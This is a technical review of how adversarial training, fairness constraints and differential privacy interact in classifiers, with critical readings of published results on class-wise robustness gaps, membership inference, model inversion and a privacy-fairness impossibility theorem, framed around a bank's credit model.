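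## Adversarial training: uneven protection and more leakage

If the bank drops the privacy noise and trains its classifier on altered records instead, the classifier should be harder to fool. But some kinds of input may gain much less protection than others, and the classifier may reveal more about its training data. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and much of it from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes (six animals and four kinds of vehicle) of 6,000 photographs each.

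### Which classes gain least

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. They then attacked both versions with projected gradient descent, letting each pixel change by up to 8/255 of its range. These are the error rates for the two hardest classes and the two easiest:

| Error (%) | Cat | Dog | Ship | Car |
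|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, ordinary training | 11.3 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Clean images, adversarial training | 34.8 | 26.9 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Attacked images, ordinary training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attacked images, adversarial training | 82.7 | 66.4 | 40.8 | 34.3 |

Over all ten classes, the adversarially trained network misclassified 15.5% of clean images and 56.4% of attacked ones. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 points for cars. Under attack, the network classified 17% of cats and 66% of cars correctly. (The running text of the paper gives slightly different error rates for cats, 32.8% on clean images and 82.4% on attacked ones.)

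Xu and colleagues' ordinary network already had an error rate about six times as high for cats as for cars, which doesn't quite support their description of the gaps under ordinary training as negligible. Adversarial training roughly tripled both error rates, which widened the gap but left the ratio at about six. Any network that is much less accurate overall might show the same wider gap on clean images. Berrada and colleagues found something similar for private training when they stopped an ordinary network early. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility but answer it only with theory. Stopping an ordinary network at 15.5% error would test it more directly. Lower overall accuracy couldn't explain the uneven protection under attack, though, because ordinary training protects no class.

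Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found accuracy gaps between classes in ordinary networks, and wider gaps after adversarial training. They fixed their protocol in a written proposal before running the main experiments. For each network, they listed how far each class's accuracy was from the average, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the similarities between the ordinary networks they compared were all above 0.93, and changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay left the similarity above 0.97. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained network had a similar pattern to an ordinary one but with larger deviations.

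Which classes do badly therefore seems to depend mostly on the data. Benz and colleagues suggest that cats and dogs do badly because they look alike, and a table of the network's mistakes is consistent with this explanation.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) also found uneven protection across classes. It scored 17 published robust CIFAR-10 models by a lower bound on how much an image must change before the model misclassifies it. Cats were the weakest class in 13 models and dogs in the other four.

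Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust models treat classes less equally, because the difference between the best and worst class tends to grow with the average score. Their tables can also be read more favorably, because the models with the highest average scores protect both cars and cats better, although cars gain much more. In the five models with the highest average scores, the worst class scores between 0.22 and 0.34, compared with 0.02 to 0.05 in the five lowest. Their Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average (0 means perfect equality), is 0.11 to 0.14 in the top five and 0.19 to 0.33 in the bottom five.

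### Why hard classes lose most

Xu and colleagues explain the effect with two classes of points. The compact class is centred at (−2, −2), with a variance of 1 in each direction. The spread-out class, which is harder to classify, is centred at (2, 2), with a variance of 2 in each direction. The attacker can change each coordinate by 0.5. The best linear classifier adds the two coordinates and compares the sum with a threshold. The sums at the two centres are −4 and 4.

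1. Ordinary training puts the threshold where it causes the fewest errors in total. The spread-out class needs more room, so the threshold is at −0.56, closer to the compact class.
2. The most damaging attack moves every point towards the other class, by 0.5 in each coordinate and so by 1 in the sum. Adversarial training therefore has to separate centres at −3 and 3, with the same spreads as before.
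3. The best threshold divides the distance between the centres roughly in proportion to the spreads. The distance is now shorter, so the extra room for the spread-out class also shrinks, and the threshold moves to −0.35.
4. The clean points still have their centres at −4 and 4. The threshold is now closer to the spread-out class than it was, so the classifier gets more of that class wrong and less of the compact class.

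The general version has d coordinates, centres at −η and η in each, and standard deviations of σ and Kσ. Ordinary training puts the threshold at −g(η), where

g(η) = (K² + 1)/(K² − 1) × dη − K × √(4d²η²/(K² − 1)² + dσ² × 2 ln K/(K² − 1))

Adversarial training with radius ε replaces η with η − ε. Since g increases with η, the threshold always moves towards the harder class. For the illustration, the formulas give these error rates:

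| Error (%) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Spread-out class, clean | 1.12 | 1.48 |
| Compact class, clean | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Spread-out class, attacked | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Compact class, attacked | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The average clean error barely changes, from 0.94% to 0.99%, but the gap between the classes almost triples. So adversarial training can widen a gap without making the classifier much worse overall, as Xu and colleagues set out to show.

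The argument explains only part of the CIFAR-10 results. In theory, adversarial training raises clean accuracy on the easy class, but the real network's clean accuracy fell even on cars. Accuracy under attack should also fall on the hard class, but it rose by 17 points on cats. Real networks have many classes and curved boundaries, and adversarial training reduces their accuracy in ways that a single moving threshold can't represent.

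### Repairing the gap between classes

Xu and colleagues also propose a repair. They split the error on attacked images into clean error (the network is wrong even without an attack) and boundary error (the network is right until someone attacks). The training procedure then works as follows:

1. Start from an adversarially trained network and set aside 300 training images from each class.
2. Measure each class's clean and boundary errors on those images.
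3. If a class's clean error is more than 5 points above the average, increase the weight on that class's clean loss in proportion to the excess.
4. If its boundary error is more than 5 points above the average, increase the weight on its boundary loss, enlarge the perturbation radius used to train that class (up to 16/255), or do both.
5. Train for a while with the new settings, then return to step 2.

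Weights alone don't do enough in step 4. When Xu and colleagues gave the boundary error of deer up to 4.5 times the weight of other classes, that error fell, but the clean error on deer rose. A larger radius for deer reduced the boundary error without raising the clean error. The results on CIFAR-10 test images were:

| Error (%) | Average, clean | Worst class, clean | Average, attacked | Worst class, attacked |
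|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.5 | 33.8 | 56.4 | 82.7 |
| Weights only | 16.0 | 22.5 | 57.6 | 73.3 |
| Radius for boundary error | 16.9 | 24.9 | 51.9 | 75.5 |
| Weights and radius for boundary error | 17.0 | 26.8 | 52.7 | 69.5 |

The last version makes the worst class 13 points more accurate under attack and lowers average clean accuracy by 1.5 points, which seems a good trade. But none of the three versions met its own 5-point limit on the test images, where the worst class's clean error was still 6.5 to 9.8 points above the average.

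Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, choose the weights more systematically. At each step, they look for the class weights that would make the total loss as large as possible while staying within a set distance, η, of equal weights. This η is a different quantity from the one in the threshold formula. The problem has an exact solution, which turns the training loss into

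average class loss + √(η × variance of the class losses)

In effect, training penalizes the network for treating classes differently. Zhi and colleagues tested the method with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the worst class rose from 18.8% with adversarial training to 32.3% with their method. Xu and colleagues' repair reached 26.4% in the same test, and the best of the other earlier methods reached 30.9%. Average robust accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but average clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points.

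Results were much weaker on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 100 test images each. The worst class's robust accuracy rose from 1% to 2%, a gain of one image.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, change the labels instead. Many networks train on soft labels, which might assign 80% to "cat" and divide the other 20% among the remaining classes. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, they gave hard classes sharper labels (95% for the correct class) and easy classes softer ones (65%). Compared with using 80% for every class, this raised robust accuracy on the two hardest classes from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, and hardly changed the average. Their full method uses a larger network to supply the soft labels and adjusts the sharpness during training, according to how badly the smaller network being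 trained does on each class.

Using different weights, radii or labels in adversarial training reduces the unevenness with little loss of average robustness, so some of the unevenness comes from how people do the training. But even in the best of these CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, an attacker can fool the network on about two thirds of the images in the worst class.

### From classes to groups of people

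All these gaps are between output classes in balanced data, such as cats and dogs, so they don't show that any group of people is treated unfairly. Xu and colleagues suggest that a robust face recogniser might protect some ethnic communities less than others, but they didn't test one. They also note that Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Robustness*, independently found unequal robustness between classes in a range of deep learning tasks.

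An accuracy gap between classes can produce an accuracy gap between groups, but the gap between groups may be much smaller. In the bank's sample, 6 of 10 people in group A repay and 4 of 10 in group B do. Suppose that after adversarial training, the classifier is correct for 90% of defaulters and 70% of repayers in both groups. Its accuracy is then 78% for group A and 82% for group B. The gap between classes is 20 points, while the accuracy gap between groups is 4 points and the equal opportunity gap is zero.

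The two-cloud argument doesn't carry over directly either. Its clouds have different labels, so moving the threshold helps one and hurts the other, but each of the bank's groups contains both repayers and defaulters. Group B's repayers would be at particular risk if their applications were closer to the decision boundary than those of group A's repayers, because the same small change would then reverse the decision for more of them. The bank could check this by measuring robust accuracy separately for the repayers in each group. The class results can't answer this question. An experiment like Rivas and Frank's, which trains for robustness and parity together, can't answer it either unless it also includes a model trained for robustness alone.

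### Membership inference

Adversarial training also tends to make membership inference easier. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences on up to three image datasets. Three train on altered images. One of these uses projected gradient descent, one replaces the fixed limit on changes with a penalty on their size, and one penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and altered images. The other three are verifiable defences, which calculate a proven upper limit on the loss under any permitted change and train the network to reduce that limit.

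The basic attack guesses that an image was in the training data if the network's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold. Song and colleagues added two versions that suit robust networks. One measures the confidence after altering the image, and the other uses the verified worst case. Half the images they tested on were training images, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. This table gives the accuracy of the best of these attacks on each network:

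| Attack accuracy (%) | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.9 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| Projected gradient descent | 68.8 | 64.5 | 75.7 |
| Penalty on size of change | 64.1 | 59.5 | 67.2 |
| Penalty on difference in outputs | 65.6 | 58.8 | 67.1 |
| Verified, by duality | 64.5 | 50.6 | Not tested |
| Verified, by abstract interpretation | 67.1 | 50.8 | Not tested |
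| Verified, by interval bounds | 76.1 | 52.7 | Not tested |

Yale Face has pictures of 38 people under different lighting, and Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothes. Song and colleagues write that all six defences increase the risk, but on Fashion-MNIST the three verifiable ones leaked less than ordinary training. Those networks fitted their training images poorly, with only 75% to 90% accuracy, so there was little difference between training images and new ones for an attack to exploit. When they trained the duality defence on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which the network could fit, attack accuracy rose from 71.5% with ordinary training to as much as 78.5%.

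Adversarial training can increase leakage because it pushes the network to give the same answer everywhere within a small region around each training image, and the network can learn to do this for those images without learning to do it for others. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with projected gradient descent classified 96% of training images correctly under attack but only 47% of test images. An attacker could alter each image, check whether the network still classifies it correctly, and guess "training image" if so. By those figures, this crude attack would be about 75% accurate, nearly as good as the best one in the table. The ordinary network classified 100% of training images and 95% of test images correctly when they were unaltered, so the same test on unaltered images would be only 52.5% accurate.

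Each training image also has more influence on the robust network. Song and colleagues removed ten training images at a time, retrained the network, and measured how much its confidence on the removed images changed. Across 60 images, the changes were larger with adversarial training than without it.

Leakage also grows with the amount of adversarial training. Attack accuracy was 57% when the network trained on altered versions of none of the CIFAR-10 images, 67% for half of them, 72% for three quarters and 76% for all. It also rose with the radius, from 67% at 2/255 to 72% at 4/255 and 76% at 8/255.

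The classes with the least protection seem to leak the most. Song and colleagues measured leakage from the robust CIFAR-10 network by class, using a stronger attack that alters each image nine ways, once toward each wrong label. The attack was 91% accurate for cats and 69% for cars. They don't give the same breakdown for an ordinary network, so adversarial training may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a network that is bad at classifying unfamiliar cats has to fit its training cats as special cases, which would cause both the weak protection and the leakage.

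Carlini and colleagues later pointed out that accuracies like these don't show how many training records an attacker could identify with near certainty. Song and colleagues also chose each threshold to suit the attack, although they note that a real attacker could estimate a good threshold by training similar networks.

The most relevant result for the bank may be the one on smartphone sensor readings, which are rows of numbers like the bank's own records. Attack accuracy on that data rose only from 55% to 60%.

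If poor generalisation causes the leak, training that generalises better should reduce it. Song and colleagues tried a penalty that keeps the network's outputs on clean and altered images similarly distributed. On Yale Face, attack accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, while robust accuracy on test images rose from 78% to 89%. On Fashion-MNIST, attack accuracy fell from 64% to 51%, and robust accuracy rose from 68% to 79%. Clean accuracy fell by two points on Yale Face and four on Fashion-MNIST. This is good evidence that robustness and resistance to membership inference can improve together, though the face network still leaked more than an ordinary one.

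Song and colleagues also tried making the network's outputs less confident without changing the predicted label. This weakened their attacks but couldn't stop the crude attack, which relies only on whether that label is correct.

### When the extra leakage shrinks or reverses

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, worked out when adversarial training should leak more and when it should leak less. He used two classes of points whose coordinates average μ in one class and −μ in the other, with standard deviation σ, and a simple linear classifier. As a measure of leakage, he took the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. With n training records and a perturbation radius ε, these loss gaps are

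ordinary: (c/√n) × e^(−nμ²/2σ²)

adversarial: (c/√n) × (e^(−n(μ − ε)²/2σ²) + e^(−n(μ + ε)²/2σ²) − e^(−nμ²/2σ²))

where c is the same constant in both. Both gaps vanish as n grows, but usually at different speeds. An attack of size ε can cancel that much of the signal μ, so the robust classifier has only μ − ε to learn from and needs more records to learn it reliably. If ε is half of μ, then (μ − ε)² is a quarter of μ², and the main term needs about four times as many records to shrink by the same exponential factor.

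With very few records, adversarial training leaks less than standard training. If σ is ten times μ and ε is half of μ, Hayes's results imply that this holds below 100 records and that adversarial training leaks more above about 110.

A large enough radius also reverses this effect. At ε = 2μ, the adversarially trained classifier has the smaller loss gap for any number of records. But at that radius an attacker can turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other, so training can't gain any robustness. Hayes accepts that such inputs hardly count as adversarial examples and says he is interested in how the training procedure affects privacy. Song and colleagues found that a larger radius meant more leakage within the range used in practice on images.

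Hayes then trained networks on different amounts of CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8/255. With 200 to 500 training images, the robust networks resisted membership inference better than the ordinary ones. This advantage has little practical value, because a ten-class network trained on 20 to 50 images per class is too inaccurate to be much use. With more images, leakage fell for both, but it fell faster for the ordinary networks, which soon leaked less. Extra data therefore reduces leakage, but a robust model needs more of it to leak as little as an ordinary one.

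### Model inversion

Model inversion, unlike membership inference, tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. An attacker with full access to a face recogniser might search for an image that it strongly identifies as a certain customer, and end up with a recognisable picture of her. The attacker doesn't need to start with a photograph of her.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) link model inversion to robustness in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*. One of their tests also shows how model inversion differs from membership inference. They trained a face recogniser on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could succeed only by memorising. It got 99.6% of the training labels right and almost none of the test labels. Membership inference would be very easy here, since an attacker could just check whether the network gives the recorded label. But model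 inversion failed, because the network had learned nothing about what each person looks like.

Torp and colleagues argue that successful inversion depends on robust features. A face recogniser can use visible features, such as the shape of a nose, or faint pixel patterns that predict the right person but mean nothing to a human. Small changes to an image destroy the faint patterns, so researchers call them non-robust features. If a network relies on them, an image built to score highly as a particular person won't look much like anyone.

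To test this, Torp and colleagues attacked face recognisers that had various defences against inversion, using both inversion and adversarial examples. They counted an inversion as successful if a separate network named the right person from the reconstructed image. These are results for one network design, with pixels changing by at most 0.0005 of their range:

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Successful inversions (%) |
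|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 89.9 | 88.2 |
| BiDO | 92.8 | 84.7 | 78.0 |
| MID | 95.0 | 77.0 | 39.1 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| NegLS | 90.6 | 76.9 | 16.0 |

BiDO and MID try to limit how much information about the images passes through the network, and TL-DMI lets the private images change only some of the network's parameters. The more these defences reduce inversion, the less robust the network becomes. Across 18 networks with these defences or none, clean accuracy and robust accuracy at three small radii together explained about 93% of the variation in successful inversions, although four predictors can fit 18 points rather easily.

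NegLS instead disrupts the gradients that the inversion attack follows. It is about as robust as MID in this test but allows fewer than half as many successful inversions. Torp and colleagues found that such defences don't follow the trade-off. Like gradient masking, they may only obstruct today's attacks, so a better attack might recover the faces.

The best evidence that non-robust features cause the protection comes from an experiment that reverses the aim of adversarial training. Torp and colleagues altered each image slightly so that the network would misclassify it as another person, then trained the network to output that person's name. This rewards reliance on non-robust features. They used this training on five of ten networks, chosen at random. Inversion succeeded 84% of the time without it and 6.5% with it.

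By the same logic, ordinary adversarial training should make inversion easier, because it pushes a network towards visible features. Torp and colleagues suggest this too, but their comparison of defences doesn't include an adversarially trained network. The largest change in the table above is only about a sixtieth of the usual 8/255, and at 8/255 every network they compared had a robust accuracy of zero. They therefore found the trade-off only among networks that are easy to fool by normal standards. If it extends to properly robust networks, more training data might not help against inversion as it does against membership inference, because a network that has learned a customer's face well would still contain what the attacker wants.

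## Fairness training under privacy attack

Suppose the bank trains for fairness alone. If its classifier does badly on the few people in group B who default, a fairness penalty can improve its performance on them. With so few examples, the easiest way to improve may be to memorise them, which would make them more vulnerable to membership inference. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found this pattern. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, found that fairness training makes standard attacks less successful, but that an attacker who compares a fair model with an ordinary one may learn more.

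### Attacks on fair face classifiers

Tian and colleagues trained small networks on three face photo datasets. The CelebA networks predicted whether a person was smiling, and the UTKFace and FairFace networks predicted whether a person was white. The protected attribute was gender. To create unfairness, they took 90% of the training images from one gender, but kept the labels and the test set balanced. They then made a fair version of each network with fair mixup, which trains on blends of examples from the two genders.

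The fairness measure was equalised odds, which requires equal opportunity and also equal approval rates among people whose true label is negative. Fair mixup cut the equalised-odds gap from 14–22 points to 4–6 points and raised accuracy on the balanced test set by up to 3 points.

The networks faced three attacks. A standard membership inference attack is trained on the outputs of a similar network. The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues compares networks trained with and without a given image, and its score here is the share of training images it identifies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Attribute inference predicts a person's gender from the network's output.

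| Attack success (%) | Ordinary network | Fair network | Both compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard membership inference, CelebA | 59.8 | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| Standard membership inference, UTKFace | 58.5 | 52.6 | 60.2 |
| Standard membership inference, FairFace | 63.6 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Likelihood ratio, CelebA | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Likelihood ratio, UTKFace | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Likelihood ratio, FairFace | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
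| Gender from outputs, CelebA | 56.5 | 47.5 | 75.2 |
| Gender from outputs, UTKFace | 66.0 | 57.0 | 77.3 |
| Gender from outputs, FairFace | 51.9 | 49.6 | 53.4 |

Every attack did worse on the fair network than on the ordinary one. A network with two possible answers gives the attacker only one number per image, because its confidences in the two answers add up to 1. The standard attack therefore just picks a threshold on that number. Fairness training lowered the network's confidence on most of its training images, which made them look more like images it hadn't seen.

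Mixup blends images, which may make any single image harder to memorise, so some of the improvement could come from the blending rather than from fairness. But on CelebA, Tian and colleagues saw the same drop with four other methods: resampling the data, reweighting it, adding a fairness constraint, and training against a second network that tries to guess gender.

The last column is for an attacker who has the outputs of both networks. Fairness training tends to lower scores for the majority group and raise them for the minority, while scores on new images change less regularly. The change in a person's score is therefore a clue to both membership and gender. An attacker could measure this change by querying a public model before and after its owner repairs a bias, and could even prompt the repair by reporting the bias.

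Having both networks seems to help an attacker only a little in identifying members of the training data. Compared with using the ordinary network alone, adding the fair one raised attack accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. The gain was 4 to 5 points with two larger network designs, but it disappeared when the training data had a 75:25 gender split instead of 90:10. The likelihood-ratio results look worse, with the share of members found roughly doubling. However, the paper reports the CelebA experiment twice, and the second table gives 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3% instead of 0.6%, 0.2% and 1.2%. So the bank's main problem would be that attackers still have the old model's answers, which leak more than the new model's.

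The results on gender are stronger, at least on two of the datasets. Someone who has a photograph can usually see the person's gender, but someone who has only an applicant's two credit scores can't. Tian and colleagues don't report a comparison of two ordinary networks trained on the same images, which would still help because a second model of any kind might help an attacker. They did find that their attack improved as the difference in fairness between the two networks grew, which suggests that fairness training accounts for part of the gain.

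DP-SGD reduced the danger but also lowered the models' accuracy somewhat. At ε = 0.85 on CelebA, an attacker comparing the networks could infer membership with 53.4% accuracy and gender with 57.3%. However, if the bank releases two models trained privately on the same records, their ε values add up, so two models at 0.85 each have a combined ε of 1.7.

### How fairness can lead to memorisation

Chang and Shokri looked at each subgroup separately. They generated 2,500 artificial records in two groups, one with 20% of the records and the other with 80%. Only a tenth of the smaller group had a negative label, which left about 50 such records, and about 25 of these were in the training set. They trained small neural networks with the reductions approach, which turns a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems with different costs for different errors. These are the results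 for the smallest subgroup:

| Accuracy (%) | On its training records | On its new records | Of membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.8 | 41.6 | 60.7 |
| Equalised odds | 81.2 | 53.8 | 68.3 |
| Equal opportunity only | 47.4 | 39.1 | 60.5 |
| Equal false-positive rates only | 83.1 | 54.5 | 67.9 |

With equalised odds, accuracy rose by 33 points on the subgroup's training records but by only 12 points on new ones, so much of the improvement was memorisation. The gain in fairness also carried over only partly. In a related run with the tightest constraint, the fairness gap fell from 37 points to 0.1 on the training data, but only from 43 to 27.5 on the test data. Membership inference on the other three subgroups stayed between 52% and 54%.

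Equal opportunity had almost no effect on leakage, although Chang and Shokri describe the patterns as similar across fairness measures. This is probably because equal opportunity compares only people with positive labels, and everyone in this subgroup has a negative one. The constraint therefore did not push the network to fit them better.

The attack accuracies in the table are probably too high, because Chang and Shokri chose the threshold that best separated each subgroup's members from its non-members, to approximate the strongest attacker. With about 25 of each, even a useless attack would score about 58% on average with a threshold chosen this way. The increase still seems real, because an attack with one threshold for all records also improved on this subgroup, from 52.9% to 60.8%.

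Similar effects occurred in decision trees trained on real data. In a law school dataset, the ordinary tree was least accurate on white students with the unfavourable label, who made up 2.7% of the records. Training for equalised odds raised accuracy on these students from 43% to 54% in the training data, but only from 11% to 12% in the test data. The success rate of membership inference against them rose from 71% to 82%. For white students with the favourable label, who made up 82% of the records, it rose only from 51.0% to 51.5%. Fairness training can therefore reduce privacy for people in a group not usually considered disadvantaged.

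The effect also grew with how much the tree could memorise. With at most 5 levels of questions, attack accuracy on the white students with the unfavourable label rose from 56% to 58%. With 15 levels, it rose from 87% to 96%.

### Why both results can hold

Adversarially trained models leaked more about their training data when they generalised poorly, and the same explanation fits both fairness studies. Tian and colleagues' networks became more accurate on new faces, so they had less need to memorise. Chang and Shokri's models had too few examples of some subgroups to learn general patterns, and the fairness constraint made them fit those examples anyway.

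The two studies also report their results differently. Tian and colleagues give one attack accuracy for all the images, most of which may come from the majority group. Suppose 90% of the tested images are of men, and fairness training lowers attack accuracy on men from 60% to 52% but raises it on women from 58% to 64%. The average would fall from 59.8% to 53.2%, as reported for CelebA. These subgroup figures are invented, but they are consistent with the published averages. The bank would need results for each group before it could tell people in its smaller groups that fairness training had made them safer.

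*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) provides such results for six real tabular datasets and the artificial one from Chang and Shokri. It tests five fairness methods on decision trees, neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. For random forests, the reductions approach generally reduced leakage more than the other methods, but it did poorly on single trees and neural networks. The same fairness method can therefore have opposite effects on privacy in different models.

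The choice of fairness method also matters. Some methods adjust a trained model's predictions without changing the model itself. Suleymanov and colleagues found that one of these brought membership inference close to random guessing but made accuracy on individual subgroups unpredictable. Chang and Shokri showed why this can happen. When they adjusted predictions to equalise the groups, attack accuracy on the smallest subgroup fell from 64% to 55%, but the model's accuracy on new records from that subgroup barely improved. The method achieved fairness mostly by cutting accuracy on the other group's negative examples from 85% to 48%.

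In all of Suleymanov and colleagues' comparisons, the smallest subgroups tended to leak the most, with or without fairness training. Their rough explanation is that if the groups follow largely separate patterns, a record's effect on the model's score for it is inversely proportional to the number of training records in its subgroup. In the artificial data, the smallest subgroup has about 25 training records and the largest ones about 500, so each record in the smallest would have about 20 times as much effect. A fairness method can change this effect by fitting the subgroup more or less closely, but it can't add people to the subgroup.

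They also added differential privacy, which brought membership inference to within two points of 50% for most subgroups, whichever fairness method they used. But the accuracy losses were uneven, as they often are in private training without a fairness method. In one bank marketing dataset, the task is to predict who will open a term deposit. Among customers who did open one, the private random forest's accuracy fell by 55 points for younger people and 43 points for older people, to below 5% in both groups. Its accuracy on everyone else rose, because it now predicted "no" for almost everybody. The bank can't use such a classifier, even though it has tiny fairness gaps and reveals almost nothing about its training data.

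### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) presented a theorem about pure differential privacy, the version with δ = 0. According to the theorem, if a training procedure satisfies pure differential privacy and always produces a classifier with an equal opportunity gap of exactly zero, the classifier can be no more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer.

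Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a mistake in their proof. They had constructed a dataset on which a certain classifier was supposed to be unfair, but it was in fact fair there. Agarwal gives a different proof, which runs as follows for the bank:

1. Suppose the procedure has some chance of producing a classifier h from the bank's data. Changing one record can reduce that chance by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can't reduce it to zero.
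2. The bank could turn its data into any other dataset by changing one record at a time. After every change h is still possible, so h is possible on every dataset.
3. The procedure promises that its classifier is always fair. Therefore h must be fair whatever population the data describe.
4. Suppose h doesn't give everybody the same answer. Then it approves some applicant in one group and declines some applicant in the other. (If the two people it treats differently are in the same group, anyone in the other group must get a different answer from one of them.)
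5. Imagine a population made up only of people with these two profiles, where some people with each profile repay. In this population, h approves every good borrower in one group and none in the other, a gap of 100 points. This contradicts step 3, so h must give everybody the same answer.

A gap of 100 points exceeds any reasonable tolerance, so Agarwal's proof also rules out approximate fairness if the procedure has to guarantee it on every run. The proof also covers demographic parity and equalised odds.

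The theorem is less of a practical obstacle than it sounds, because it counts any chance of an unfair classifier above zero as a failure. With ε = 1, if the procedure is certain to produce a particular classifier from one dataset, its probability of producing the same classifier from a dataset that differs in 100 records need only be at least about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A bank could accept that risk of an unfair classifier. Agarwal's proof also allows any population, including the absurd one in step 5, and he suggests that restricting the proof to realistic populations might change the result.

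The proof fails at step 1 when δ is positive, because changing one record may then reduce a small probability to zero. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) uses this difference to explain why algorithms that combine equalised odds with (ε, δ)-differential privacy don't contradict the theorem. DP-SGD also has a positive δ. Its noise leaves every setting of the parameters possible, so it can't guarantee exact fairness on every run either, but the theorem doesn't rule out near fairness on almost every run.

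Cummings and colleagues prove that a private learner can achieve this weaker goal. Given enough data, it is very likely to find a classifier that is approximately fair and nearly as accurate as the best one available to it. They also give an efficient algorithm that is private, useful and approximately fair with high probability. *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (2024) offers another algorithm with guarantees for privacy, fairness and accuracy.

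*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that for some populations, even without privacy, no classifier that satisfies exact equal opportunity can be more accurate than a constant one. The size of the bank's smaller groups is probably a bigger worry than this theorem. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) relates the trade-off between privacy and fairness to the sizes and frequencies of subpopulations, in results that hold for any type of model.

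### Measuring fairness without a list of who is in which group

To measure a gap between groups, the bank has to know which group each applicant belongs to. That information is sensitive, and the law may restrict its collection. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) started from this problem in *Differentially Private Fair Learning* and designed fair training methods that keep the protected attribute private. Their simplest method uses each applicant's group to make a decision, which may itself count as unequal treatment.

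Local differential privacy goes further by adding random noise to each answer before anyone analyses it. The classic method is randomised response. With two groups, each person reports their true group with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1, and the other group otherwise. Each report reveals little about the person who made it, but the bank can still estimate the gap. The approval rates in its sample of twenty were 60% and 30%, but with noisy reports they would be about 52% and 38% on average, a gap of 14 points. Since the bank knows how often people report the wrong group, it can divide by 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46 to recover the true gap of 30 points. Dividing also magnifies random error, so the bank would need nearly five times as many people for the same precision.

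LinkedIn uses randomised response as one part of a larger system, which Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe. Only about 6% of its US members have reported their race or ethnicity, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The system therefore works as follows:

1. One team estimates the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial or ethnic categories, using surname, location and census tables.
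2. It combines these estimates with the members' own reports, after adding noise to the reports by randomised response.
3. A product team supplies the ranking system's scores and outcomes.
4. The two teams match and combine their data in encrypted form, and decrypt only the group totals.
5. They delete all the data on individual members.

LinkedIn has used the system to measure unfairness in two of its ranking systems. The encryption protects the data during the calculation, while randomised response protects the members' own reports if someone compares the results of repeated runs. Neither can correct a misleading surname estimate, and the system does not remove the unfairness it measures.

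Training a fair classifier on noisy group labels is also possible. *Fair learning with private demographic data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) trains a classifier with the noisy labels and then adjusts its predictions to satisfy equalised odds. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2025) uses the noise itself as the fairness method. It proves that randomised response never widens the gap between groups' rates of positive labels in the training data. For two groups, it also finds the noise that narrows this gap most at a given ε. Under this noise, members of the larger group report a group at random, and members of the smaller one report the truth with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2, or 82% at ε = 1.

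Ghoukasian and Asoodeh trained boosted decision trees on this data, with gender as the protected attribute, and tested them on people's true groups. On a law school dataset, their noise nearly halved the parity and equal opportunity gaps at weaker privacy levels, and accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on the true labels. On Adult, the gaps narrowed by at least 2 points. At ε = 1, their method slightly beat a leading method that adjusts predictions after training. Both were 86.1% accurate on Adult, but the parity gap was 11.0 points with their method and 11.5 with the other.

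These results are encouraging, but the noise may work mainly by making gender less useful as an input. Completely random labels would have much the same effect as deleting the gender column. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh compare their models with one that sees everyone's true gender, but not with one that doesn't see gender. A bank that already leaves gender out might gain little.

Their theory doesn't fill this gap. They prove that a smaller gap in the training labels leads to a smaller parity gap in certain optimal classifiers, but only if the noise leaves the groups' proportions unchanged. The noise they find to be best always changes those proportions when the groups differ in size. For example, if a third of the people were women, about 61% of the records would be labeled "woman" at ε = 1.

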